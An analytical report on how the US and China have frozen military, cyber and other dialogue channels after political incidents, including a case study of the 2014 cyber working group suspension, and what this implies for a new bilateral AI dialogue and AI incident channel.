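# Suspension of US–China dialogue channels after political incidents, and what it implies for AI safety talks

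## What the channels are and how one is frozen

The US and Chinese governments talk through standing channels, from yearly meetings of defence officials to telephone lines between ministries. When a political dispute breaks out, one side, most often China, sometimes halts talks on a subject that had little to do with the dispute. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own. Within three days China's foreign ministry had called off three sets of military talks and stopped cooperation or talks on five other matters, including drug control and climate change. In this report, a freeze means any deliberate halt of this kind, whatever the two governments call it.

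Since September 2026, the practice of suspending dialogue has mattered for artificial intelligence too. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. It is unclear whether either arrangement would survive the next indictment, arms sale or shootdown. In *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, Shattuck (2026) sees the AI talks at "immense risk of suspension" if an American politician or the administration acts in support of Taiwan. Judging that risk requires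 knowing what the existing channels are and what happens to them when a government stops talking.

### The channels

At the top level, the two presidents meet and telephone each other, as do ministers and their counterparts. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary), met China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, in October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng handle economic issues. They also lead the AI dialogue, which falls under their trade talks and has already had a first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Leaders and ministers can settle matters that lower officials have no authority to settle, including ending a freeze. As Shattuck recounts, it took a summit between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2023 to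 restore the military talks that Beijing had called off fifteen months earlier.

A working group is a more modest channel, in which officials from the ministries concerned meet on one subject, compare complaints and try to narrow them. A current example is the group on agriculture under the bilateral Board of Trade, which first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November 2026. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports "frank" exchanges on market access and farm regulations, but no specific agreement. That is normal for a first meeting, and it also means that the loss of such a group attracts little attention at the time.

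The military talks figure in most of the freezes. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998 grew out of a draft on safety at sea and in the air, which the American side gave to China's defence minister in December 1996 (Thayer, 2012). Under the agreement, the two militaries discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Officers from US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, and from the Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces meet officers from the navy and air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The US Coast Guard also took part in the Shanghai round of April 2025, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described as a meeting of a semi-annual working group. A more senior session takes place once a year. Colonel Ian Francis, who headed the American delegation in 2024, called the working group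 the command's "primary means" of discussing air and sea safety directly with the PLA (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024).

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) cover policy, and civilians lead the American side. The 19th annual round took place in Washington in December 2025. According to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), Alvaro Smith, the deputy assistant secretary responsible for China, met Major General Ye Jiang, deputy director of the office for international military cooperation under the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Smith argued for a wider range of contacts between the two militaries to support strategic stability and help calm crises. An older series, the Defense Consultative Talks, dates from 1997 and appears in some of the earlier episodes.

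Theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region, also speak directly. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. Of the regular talks, these calls come closest to reaching the people who would be in charge during a clash at sea.

A crisis line is for unscheduled calls in the hours after an event such as a collision or a missile launch, and it works only if someone picks up. Kevin Chen of the Singapore research school RSIS, in *A Crisis in Communication* (2023), counts three such lines between Washington and Beijing: one between the presidents, from 1998; one between the defence ministries, from 2008; and one for incidents in space, from 2015. The United States had long sought the defence line, and the PLA agreed to it when Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited China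 in November 2007. Such lines have also had peaceful uses. Bill Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, and Beijing has reportedly accepted holiday greetings by hotline.

The AI incident channel is more like these lines than a working group. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

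Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In Track 1.5 meetings, officials meet with outside experts, and in Track II meetings the experts meet without officials. Think tanks and universities usually host both of these kinds. Much of the meetings' appeal is that no participant can commit a government to anything. In a commentary for RSIS, Chen recommends them as a low-commitment way for American and Chinese officers to find out that they use the same terms differently, but grants that wider tensions may spoil these meetings too.

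### Four acts that the press calls "cutting off talks"

News reports tend to treat different kinds of freeze as the same. Defense News (2024) wrote that in 2022 China "scuppered" the MMCA "and all other military channels", but Beijing's announcement was narrower. *ITOW* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, prints the Chinese text beside a translation. The ministry used the verb for "cancel" (取消) for three military items (the DPCT, the MMCA meetings and a call between theatre commanders) and the verb for "suspend" (暂停) for the five civilian ones. The list does not include the defence telephone link.

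Suspension is the most public way to freeze a channel. A ministry announces it, often as a "countermeasure", Beijing's word for a response to a named act by the other side. All work under the channel then stops. The channel still exists, so the ministry can lift the suspension without negotiating a new agreement, but it has to find an occasion when doing so will not look like a retreat. In May 2014, after the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, China suspended the activities of a joint working group on cyber issues but did not formally leave the group.

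Cancelling a meeting in principle affects only that meeting, and officials can reverse it by picking another date. A side can also cancel without announcing it, as in 2020, when the Chinese delegation did not appear at MMCA talks after a disagreement over the agenda. But a cancellation can last if nobody sets a new date. None of the three "cancelled" sets of talks took place in the rest of 2022 or in 2023, so the choice of verb looks less important now than it did at the time. When talks are yearly, the gap between rounds can be much longer than the freeze itself. The DPCT had last met in September 2021, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, so when the talks resumed in January 2024, the two sides had gone 28 months without a round, although the freeze had lasted only 17.

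Postponing a public visit is itself public, but it is a mild step because it implies that the visit will still happen. In February 2023, Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, postponed a trip to Beijing when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. He went in June, though some accounts say he cancelled the February trip.

A government can decline a call without announcing it, so outsiders learn of the refusal only if one side tells them. The government that declined can reverse course by answering the next call. A refusal does little harm in a quiet week, but during an incident it may do more harm than a long suspension, because the call was needed at that moment. After American forces shot the balloon down, China's defence ministry declined to let its minister speak to US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

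A government can also narrow a channel without closing it. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a survey for the US Congress, describes how this happened after an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. A Defense Department memo outlined a suspension of military contacts, but the White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld settled for approving contacts one by one.

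### The main episodes since 1999

| Date | Trigger | Who froze what | When contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China: senior military exchanges, arms-control consultations, human-rights dialogue | Military talks in January 2000 |
| April 2001 | Collision of a US EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter | United States: military contacts, limited to case-by-case approval | Defense Consultative Talks in late 2002 |
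| October 2008 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: military exchanges | Early 2009 |
| January 2010 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: military exchanges | Late 2010 |
| May 2014 | US indictment of five Chinese officers for hacking | China: activities of the cyber working group | In a new format, December 2015 |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China: three sets of military talks, five areas of civilian cooperation or talks | Military talks between January and September 2024 |
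| February 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States, and its shootdown | United States: Blinken's visit; China: Austin's call | Blinken's visit in June 2023; defence ministers' call in April 2024 |
| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China: consultations on arms control and non-proliferation | Not before Biden left office in January 2025 |

Disputes over Taiwan led to half of the suspensions in the table. The United States suspended contacts in two of the rows. A table that began earlier would also include its suspension of military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989. According to Kan, that suspension lasted until the autumn of 1993, which is longer than any of the military freezes above.

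The table includes only shocks that led to a freeze, so it doesn't show how often shocks cause one. The date in the last column marks a first meeting, which may come well before a full recovery. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume the military talks, but the MMCA working group did not meet until April 2024, and the theatre commanders did not speak until that September.

### Linkage and insulation

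Linkage means making talks on one subject depend on conduct in another. Shattuck traces the policy to Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. Nixon told his defence secretary that the Soviets must not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while they exploited tension in another, and he threatened to cancel a summit to make Moscow limit its support for North Vietnam. The reasoning is that if the other side wants the talks, it can be made to give concessions in return for them. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador, thought this was a mistake. He compared negotiations to spins of a roulette wheel, with no necessary connection between one and the next.

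A government can link one issue to another in advance, by setting a condition, or afterwards, by imposing a penalty. In 1993 Clinton tied China's trade status to its human rights record, and he dropped the condition a year later although the record had not improved. Beijing's measures of August 2022 were a penalty for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They also affected the Biden administration, which conducted the frozen talks but had no authority to stop Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, from going.

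Governments can also undo a link, as the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did in the late 1980s when he separated a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles from a larger arms-control package. Insulation is more ambitious than a one-time separation like this, because the two sides arrange a channel so that it keeps working whenever relations elsewhere are bad. They might promise in advance not to retaliate through it, which is roughly what Shattuck proposes, or leave it to technical staff whose work attracts little attention.

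Neither device can keep a government in talks it has decided to stop. The MMCA is a signed agreement about safety at sea, about as technical as military talks get, and Beijing cancelled its meetings anyway. In the RSIS commentary, Chen expected new official mechanisms to end the same way. Insulation can give a government more to lose from a freeze, or make the freeze harder to justify in public.

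The link also persists when relations are good. In July 2026 Smith told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", as Robson (2026) reported in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. At the same event the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement and named four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, including Taiwan.

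## Four views on why talks are frozen and whether it matters

Smith and Xie were restating positions that their governments have held for years. American officials have mostly argued that the two militaries should talk whatever else is going on. Chinese officials answer that Washington must first stop doing the things that make talks pointless. Some Americans think their own government wants the talks too much, and a few scholars would rather protect a handful of channels than settle that argument. Each position rests on claims about how the two governments behave, many of which can be checked against the record.

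### Beijing's view: no talks without sincerity

Chinese officials blame Washington for freezes in dialogue. In August 2022 Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesman, called the cancellation of military talks a necessary warning and a proportionate defence of sovereignty, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He accused the United States of creating a crisis while claiming to want to manage it. An unnamed military expert in the same article said that restoring the channels would depend on what Washington did to correct its mistakes.

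That December, Tan Kefei, another spokesman, asked Washington to show sincerity and "actively create conditions and atmosphere" for military ties to recover, China Daily reported. He also said working-level contact between the two militaries had not stopped. That claim lets Chinese officials present a freeze as a limited step that suspends some meetings but maintains basic contact.

Chinese officers have attached fairly definite demands to the word "sincerity". Erickson (2019), in *US China Military to Military Relations*, lists the usual ones: end arms sales to Taiwan, terminate the Taiwan Relations Act, rewrite the American defence law that restricts contacts with the PLA, and stop reconnaissance near China's coast. In 2023 Beijing also wanted Washington to lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, which it had imposed in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. A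 president could lift those sanctions or reduce reconnaissance flights on his own authority, but would need Congress to change the laws.

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at Tsinghua University, supported the demand that the US lift its sanctions on Li. The Pentagon said it had no need to remove them because they did not legally prevent Li from meeting Austin. In *Why the US must revoke sanctions on China’s defence minister*, Zhou (2023) called this hypocrisy. He argued that the sanctions were themselves a precondition and soured the atmosphere before any talks began.

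A deeper argument is that the two militaries have never really been discussing the same thing. Zhou writes in *China has exercised maximum restraint on South China Sea* that "safety" means the safety of aircraft, ships and crews to Americans, but the security of sovereignty and interests to China. Hu Bo, a maritime scholar at Peking University, describes the same dispute inside the MMCA, where China wants sovereignty and strategic questions on the agenda and the United States mainly wants to discuss operational safety. Hu (2022) adds in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management* that the rules of behaviour the two militaries agreed in 2014 and 2015 need a positive political atmosphere to work. On this view, a meeting about how to intercept a spy plane safely does not address China's actual complaint, which is the plane's presence.

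Freeman and McFarland (2026) describe a "root cause" argument in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. They write that Beijing regards American interest in crisis mechanisms as a distraction from what it considers the real source of instability, which is Washington's failure to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect its "core interests".

Beijing's position rests mainly on the claims that a freeze is a measured step short of force and that a particular provocation causes it. But in August 2022 the freeze did not replace a show of force. It came with large exercises around Taiwan in which, as Shattuck recounts, the PLA fired missiles over the island.

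The second claim has a timing problem. In July 2022, weeks before Pelosi landed in Taipei, China Daily's *Call for 'guardrails' nothing but blether* (2022) already found "no sincerity at all" in American calls for guardrails, because a US destroyer had sailed near islands that China claims. If ordinary patrols prove insincerity, the atmosphere is never right for talks. Yet the two militaries often meet anyway. China Daily (2026) reports that the PLA restated its opposition to close-in reconnaissance after a 2026 meeting in Hawaii, so the objection did not keep its officers away. Something besides the patrols must determine when Beijing stops talking.

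Some Chinese experts see value in talking. Zhang Tuosheng, in an essay that CSIS translated, calls crisis management the "primary and strategic task" in the security relationship. Zhou was angry about the sanctions but still thought that talking at cross-purposes was better than not talking.

If Beijing's account is right, similar provocations should lead to similar freezes, and contact should resume after Washington changes its conduct. Talks resuming while the arms sales, patrols and sanctions all continued would be evidence against the account.

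### The argument that crisis lines encourage risk-taking

Beijing has a more specific reason to distrust crisis lines. Freeman and McFarland's title compares such a line to a seatbelt for a driver who likes to speed. When an American plane flies close to the Chinese coast, part of the risk is a collision that neither government can control. A phone line that helps ministers calm things down reduces that risk for the United States, so the Pentagon can order more flights.

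Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, trace this reasoning to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who described brinkmanship as relying on a "threat that leaves something to chance". A mechanism that leaves less to chance weakens the threat, which may make one side more willing to risk a crisis.

The clearest statements of the argument come from outside observers of Beijing's thinking. In Breaking Defense's *Why a US Navy admiral says China won’t pick up the military hotline* (2023), Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, says the Chinese see a hotline as an American "safety net" and suggests that they withhold it in the hope of making American forces more cautious. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that Tong Zhao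 of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese leaders fear effective hotlines would embolden American surveillance near China.

Scholars at Chinese institutions come close to the same argument. The Jamestown article quotes Hu Bo as writing that major powers in a crisis want to prevent incidents, but also to limit the adversary without sacrificing much and to keep their freedom of action. Wang Xue of Nanjing University says that China refuses calls as a way to show resolve and exert pressure. Neither is quoted as saying outright that a hotline causes more American patrols, but both treat hotlines as instruments of competition. Hu also favours a new hotline between theatre commanders, so a scholar can think this way without opposing hotlines.

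Yun Sun, writing in Foreign Affairs (2023), goes further. She thinks Beijing values silence as leverage. In her view, it knows that the lack of contact worries Washington and hopes the worry will lead the United States to reduce its military presence near China. This works only if American commanders become more cautious when nobody answers, and one of her own examples casts some doubt on that. At the end of May 2023, more than nine months into the freeze, a Chinese fighter flew right in front of an American reconnaissance plane. American reconnaissance flights had therefore continued during the freeze, though they might have been more frequent with the lines open.

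Stokes and Cooper also point out that crisis mechanisms can make it safer for China to take risks. In their account, Beijing has prioritised these mechanisms only for direct conventional conflict with the US military, where it fears losing control of escalation. It has resisted them for coast guards and with most of its weaker neighbours, where it expects to stay in control. Assuring China that American forces will not escalate could therefore encourage it to press those neighbours harder.

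Slow decision-making may explain why China leaves calls unanswered. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders deliberate slowly, and their political system leaves no room for rival generals to talk in real time. Freeman and McFarland likewise write that nobody on the Chinese side wants to speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The Jamestown article instead concludes that Beijing's silence is deliberate and means that Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. If slow deliberation is the cause, China should answer late in most crises but eventually make contact. A deliberate refusal could last for months, though Beijing could make an exception whenever it feared escalation.

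### The open-lines view: talks are not a reward

Austin gave the best-known statement of the Biden administration's position at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. "Dialogue is not a reward," he said. "It is a necessity." On this view, ships and aircraft will keep meeting whether or not the governments are on good terms, and officers who distrust each other are more likely to misread what they see. Making talks depend on good relations would therefore remove them when they are most needed.

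Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon official at the time, said that sitting down with an adversary helps each side learn what the other considers escalatory. She compared China with Russia. George Washington University reported that the United States had tried to manage the risk of escalation with Russia despite the invasion of Ukraine. Paul Haenle, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), argued that without a way to defuse a crisis, an accidental collision is more likely to grow into a full-scale conflict. Finkelstein (2023), of the research organisation CNA, thought it imperative to restart substantive military communication.

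The historical case draws on a failure and a success. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1950 Beijing warned indirectly that it might enter the Korean War, and Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously. China did enter, with calamitous results. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which they used dozens of times. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises".

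Whether the Soviet example applies to China is less clear. Hu Bo argues that China is less able to be open because it lacks the rough military parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts building its retaliatory forces, and keeping them secret, ahead of reassurance. Freeman and McFarland cite both scholars and conclude that Washington should keep negotiating crisis mechanisms but stop relying on them in a crisis.

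The Obama administration also believed in keeping military contacts going. In 2014, the year of the hacking indictment, it agreed two memoranda with Beijing, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on encounters at sea and in the air. But Evan Medeiros, who handled Asia on Obama's National Security Council, had little faith in hotlines. Stokes and Cooper quote him asking in which US–China crises they had been useful and answering "not many".

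The United States has also not followed Austin's principle consistently. Washington treated a meeting as something to withhold when Blinken postponed his Beijing trip over the balloon. A defender could reasonably say that a public visit carries political meaning and a private telephone call does not, but would then be conceding part of Beijing's point about atmosphere.

The open-lines view is right only if contact reduces the danger during an incident and Beijing comes to see that silence endangers China too. If Chinese leaders think silence frightens only Americans, telling them that dialogue is necessary confirms that it is worth withholding.

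### The sceptics: eagerness gives Beijing leverage

American sceptics of engagement start from that last worry. Two prominent sceptics are Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. They argue that the United States should try to win its competition with China rather than merely manage it. On this view, holding many meetings is a poor measure of success, and officials who need the meetings bargain from a weak position.

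At a hearing of the committee in July 2023, Representative Carlos Gimenez repeatedly asked Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, when a high-ranking Chinese official had last requested a meeting. Kritenbrink did not answer directly. Gimenez suggested that the United States might look to the world like a junior partner asking for attention. Kritenbrink disagreed, but Gimenez cut him off before he could explain. Elsewhere in the hearing, Kritenbrink said that the administration had pursued its diplomacy with China from "a position of confidence and strength". Still, Gimenez's question was fair, since Admiral John Aquilino of Indo-Pacific Command had by then kept a request to speak to his Chinese counterparts open for more than two years, as Breaking Defense noted.

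If Washington visibly wants a channel more than Beijing does, Beijing can ask for a concession to open it or threaten to close it after an offence. Kan's survey for Congress mentions the concern that the value American officials place on military contacts may give the PLA too much leverage. Sceptics also doubt Beijing's explanation that the atmosphere is wrong for talks. Foreign Policy's *Why Xi Is Ghosting Biden* (2023) pointed out that in six months without speaking to Biden, Xi had made time for Vladimir Putin and for delegations from France, Germany and Brazil. The article called the silence part of a war of attrition against American influence.

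The more serious criticism is that Washington holds back to keep talks going. A government that wants a minister's visit to go well has a reason to delay sanctions, export controls or a firm response to an incident until the visit is over. The visit then produces an agreement to hold another one, which gives the government a reason to delay again. Stokes and Cooper quote the China scholar Orville Schell, who found that Beijing expects Washington to bear "primary responsibility" for being flexible when the relationship is in crisis.

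The sanctions on Li Shangfu come close to an example of Washington making a concession to secure a meeting. When Beijing made lifting them a condition for a meeting with Austin, Biden said that his administration was considering it. The State Department walked back the remark, and Beijing then rejected the meeting, as Yun Sun recounts. A sceptic can fairly say that Washington had begun to discuss a concession before China offered anything, but Washington did not lift the sanctions.

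A second possible example is the 2024 clash at Second Thomas Shoal, when Chinese sailors with knives and machetes injured Filipino navy personnel. *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War* (Passey, 2024) reports that American officials urged caution and stressed closer communication. That response also fits the charge, but a government might urge caution simply because it doesn't want a war over a shoal. To show that Washington shows restraint in exchange for talks, sceptics would need evidence of a measure that officials had ready and then held back for the sake of a meeting.

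They would also need to show that the meetings achieve little. Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum warned in a 2022 Pacific Forum paper that another hotline would give false hope of resolving disputes quickly in a crisis. The political scientist Michael Beckley told Lawfare that diplomacy is necessary but cannot keep the peace without a balance of power that deters both sides, and that large concessions can make matters worse. He stops short of arguing for an end to talks, and many supporters of open lines of communication could accept his position.

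Sceptics propose that Washington stop asking for talks, or at least stop appearing anxious for them. If they are right, Beijing should resume talks when Washington shows indifference or applies pressure. Yun Sun doubts this. She thinks more American patrols and drills would make the region less stable and might still fail to bring the PLA into a meaningful conversation.

### The insulation view: keep a few channels out of it

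Advocates of insulation would protect talks only on the few subjects where suspending them would hurt both countries. They don't expect either government to stop offending the other. Shattuck argues that Washington should persuade Beijing to separate AI and nuclear risk from the disagreement over Taiwan.

He argues in part that linkage has served China badly. When Beijing boycotted Lithuanian goods over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius, Lithuania found other markets, and in 2026 Beijing agreed to reopen its own mission there at a lower diplomatic rank. Washington could also copy the tactic by making a trade deal depend on Chinese military restraint around Taiwan. These are good reasons for Beijing to be wary of linkage in general, but they are a weaker basis for predicting what will happen to dialogue. Lithuania could replace its Chinese customers, whereas the United States cannot replace China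 in talks about Chinese AI systems.

Shattuck also thinks that Beijing chose its targets in 2022 knowing that the cancellations would hurt the United States more than China. This implies that a channel is safest when both sides would lose about equally from closing it. Talks that Washington prioritises and Beijing regards as a favour would be bad candidates for insulation from political incidents, however technical their subject.

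Freeman and McFarland put more weight on keeping channels inconspicuous. They cite the regular talks that ran quietly from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, even though the two governments did not recognise each other and Eisenhower repeatedly threatened China with nuclear attack. Historians and officials have credited these talks with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments, though the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches". Freeman and McFarland would revive low-profile meetings like these and add a non-partisan coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who could stay on when presidents change.

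They also discuss a proposal by the risk analyst Christian Ruhl for a text-based hotline. The receiving side could acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior Chinese official could confirm that a warning had arrived without committing his superiors to anything. This would help if calls go unanswered because Beijing decides slowly, but much less if Beijing wants to leave Washington without an answer.

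Kevin Chen, in the RSIS commentary, would reserve hotlines for true emergencies, hoping that Chinese officials would stop seeing them as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for Americans. China's border with India offers some encouragement for narrow channels. At least six hotlines connect local commanders there, and the Jamestown article describes the border link as the only Chinese hotline that works for immediate crisis management, without the usual 48-hour window for a response. Relations between the two armies have not been warm, but the commanders face immediate clashes, which gives both sides an obvious reason to answer.

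Hu Bo argues that even agreed military rules need a decent political atmosphere, which challenges the view that talks can be insulated from politics. If he is right, a technical subject gives a channel little protection, and equal value to both sides may not be enough either. His claim can be tested by checking whether channels that both sides needed, or that few people noticed, survived disputes that closed others.

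### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement turns on what happened after particular shocks:

- Does a public accusation end talks on the same subject? In a debate in May 2014 with Robert Daly and others, Chen Weihua said that the hacking indictment had destroyed the mood for cyber talks. Graham Webster replied that suspending unproductive talks did no great harm. Chen's view implies that progress would have to wait for Washington to back down, while Webster's leaves room for pressure to produce something better.
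- Does Beijing freeze the talks that Washington values most? If it does, the freezes look more like leverage than like the natural result of a bad atmosphere.
- Is a crisis line answered during a crisis? Supporters of open lines need it to be, at least sometimes. The timing of the refusals should also help to separate deliberate silence from slow decision-making.
- Can talks on shared dangers be kept apart from politics? Nuclear weapons, drugs and climate change are the obvious tests, since both countries have something to lose.
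- After which shocks did the talks go on? If Beijing kept talking after an offence as serious as those that led to freezes, the offence alone cannot explain what it does.

The risk of suspension for the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel depends largely on these answers and on whether Beijing sees AI safety as its own need or as something Washington wants.

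## Does a public accusation end talks on the same subject?

Most suspensions of dialogue follow an incident that has little to do with the subject of the talks. In May 2014, however, the United States charged Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended the group in which the two governments discussed hacking. Chen Weihua and Graham Webster argued that month over how much damage this had done, before either could know how the talks would resume.

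### From the working group to the indictment

John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, announced the cyber working group on 13 April 2013, according to Arms Control Today (2013). The United States had proposed it. Nelson wrote in *The Limits of Cybersecurity Talks* that Washington wanted to press China over the theft of trade secrets. She expected little progress in the short term.

China joined the working group even though Americans were already publicly accusing it of hacking. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a report that attributed years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the PLA. In May the Pentagon's annual report to Congress accused the Chinese government and military of hacking American government and commercial networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts that Chinese spokespeople called such claims groundless. (FireEye, another American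 security company, bought Mandiant after the 2013 report.)

China soon had grounds for an accusation of its own. In June Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a Hong Kong newspaper that the United States had carried out more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide. He said many of the targets were in mainland China or Hong Kong. The BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets* reports that the group's first meeting went ahead in July, led by Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry.

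They met in Washington on 8 July 2013. A State Department fact sheet from that month, quoted in The Washington Times (2014), describes a "civilian-military" group that agreed to work on cooperative activities and to keep discussing norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Painter said both sides had made "practical proposals", according to *China, US hold talks on cyber security* (Chen, China Daily, 2013). The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Americans also raised commercial espionage. Officials planned a second meeting by the end of the year.

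None of this had achieved much yet. A more substantial agreement came that June at the United Nations, where a group of experts from 15 countries accepted that existing international law applies in cyberspace. Arms Control Today reports that China had previously opposed that position, and that its agreement with the United States made the consensus possible.

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, which Mandiant had named fifteen months earlier. Its announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, lists 31 counts covering 2006 to 2014, including computer fraud, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The alleged victims were five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, and the steelworkers' union. According to prosecutors, one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse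 while it was building nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its correspondence with lawyers in a trade case.

The department had never before charged known state actors with hacking. Robert Anderson of the FBI explained the decision in remarks published as Anderson (2014), *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*: "Diplomatic efforts and public exposure have failed to curtail these activities." The Washington Times reported that officials had planned the announcement for at least a year, about as long as the working group had existed. The grand jury had returned the charges on 1 May, according to a copy of an FBI wanted notice on ccinfo.nl. American officials were therefore preparing a prosecution while their colleagues discussed cooperation, and Beijing had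 some reason to feel that it had been dealing with only part of the US government.

### What Beijing stopped and what it left alone

Qin Gang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded within hours. In the ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), he said China would suspend the group's activities because of a "lack of sincerity on the part of the US" in solving cyber issues through dialogue. He called the charges fabricated, told Washington to withdraw them and warned that China would react further as the situation developed.

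Beijing protested through several diplomatic and military channels. It summoned the American ambassador, Max Baucus (DW, *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges*, 2014), and the acting military attaché. Its own ambassador, Cui Tiankai, complained at the State Department. According to Time, the defence ministry said the charges did "serious damage" to trust between the two militaries.

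Cui made a better argument than the one about sincerity. He told CNN that the group depended on both sides' commitment to deal with cyber problems through dialogue, and that the United States had undermined the group's "very basis" by acting alone. *China demands cyber charges be dropped* (Chen and Li, 2014) reported that China had indicated it would not resume the talks unless Washington revoked the indictment. The article quoted no official saying so, but the condition was specific enough to check later.

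Some reporters also saw a campaign against American technology companies. The Diplomat (2014) described a "strategy of economic retribution" in which China barred government offices from using Microsoft's Windows 8, began security reviews of technology firms and, according to Bloomberg, considered removing IBM servers from its banks. Asian Legal Business reported that the State Department said the charges did not justify retaliation against American businesses. But Emsisoft's *Global Security Alert* traces the Windows 8 ban to a notice of 16 May, three days before the Justice Department announced the charges, so the ban cannot have been a response to them. Snowden's disclosures had also been hurting IBM's and Cisco's sales in China since the previous year. Of these measures, Beijing explicitly tied only the suspension to the indictment.

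Beijing still hosted the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual ministerial meeting to which the working group belonged, in July 2014, seven weeks after the suspension. Kerry raised cyber theft there and said afterwards that the two militaries would hold more exercises and visits, according to U.S. Pacific Command's *U.S. State and Treasury Secretaries at Beijing Press Conference* (2014). Military contacts continued even though the accused men were military officers, and the two governments agreed on their two military memoranda that November.

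Beijing's narrow response suggests that it chose the channel for its subject. It had tolerated earlier accusations on that subject, and Chinese officials still came to talks in July 2013 after Mandiant had blamed the same unit in February and the Pentagon had blamed the Chinese military in May. In 2014 the American government criminally charged named serving officers and displayed their photographs. China could deny a report and keep talking, but it was harder to meet with a government that was trying to arrest its soldiers over an item on the agenda. Even charges do not always have this effect, since Beijing suspended no talks after several later hacking indictments. The difference between an accusation and criminal charges could still matter if either government blamed the other for an AI-driven attack.

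### Sixteen months without the group

American officials tried to revive the group almost immediately. A White House adviser was optimistic before the July 2014 meeting, but FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014) reports that the American officials made no progress. Yang Jiechi, the state councillor who oversaw foreign policy, said only that the United States should "create conditions" for talks. According to NDTV, Yang told Kerry in Boston in October that "mistaken U.S. practices" made it difficult to resume talks.

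Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014* that both countries were losing out, because they shared an interest in building confidence about cyber conflict and in stopping third parties from attacking critical infrastructure. Other forums dealt with these matters, but he thought real progress needed a dedicated channel between the two governments.

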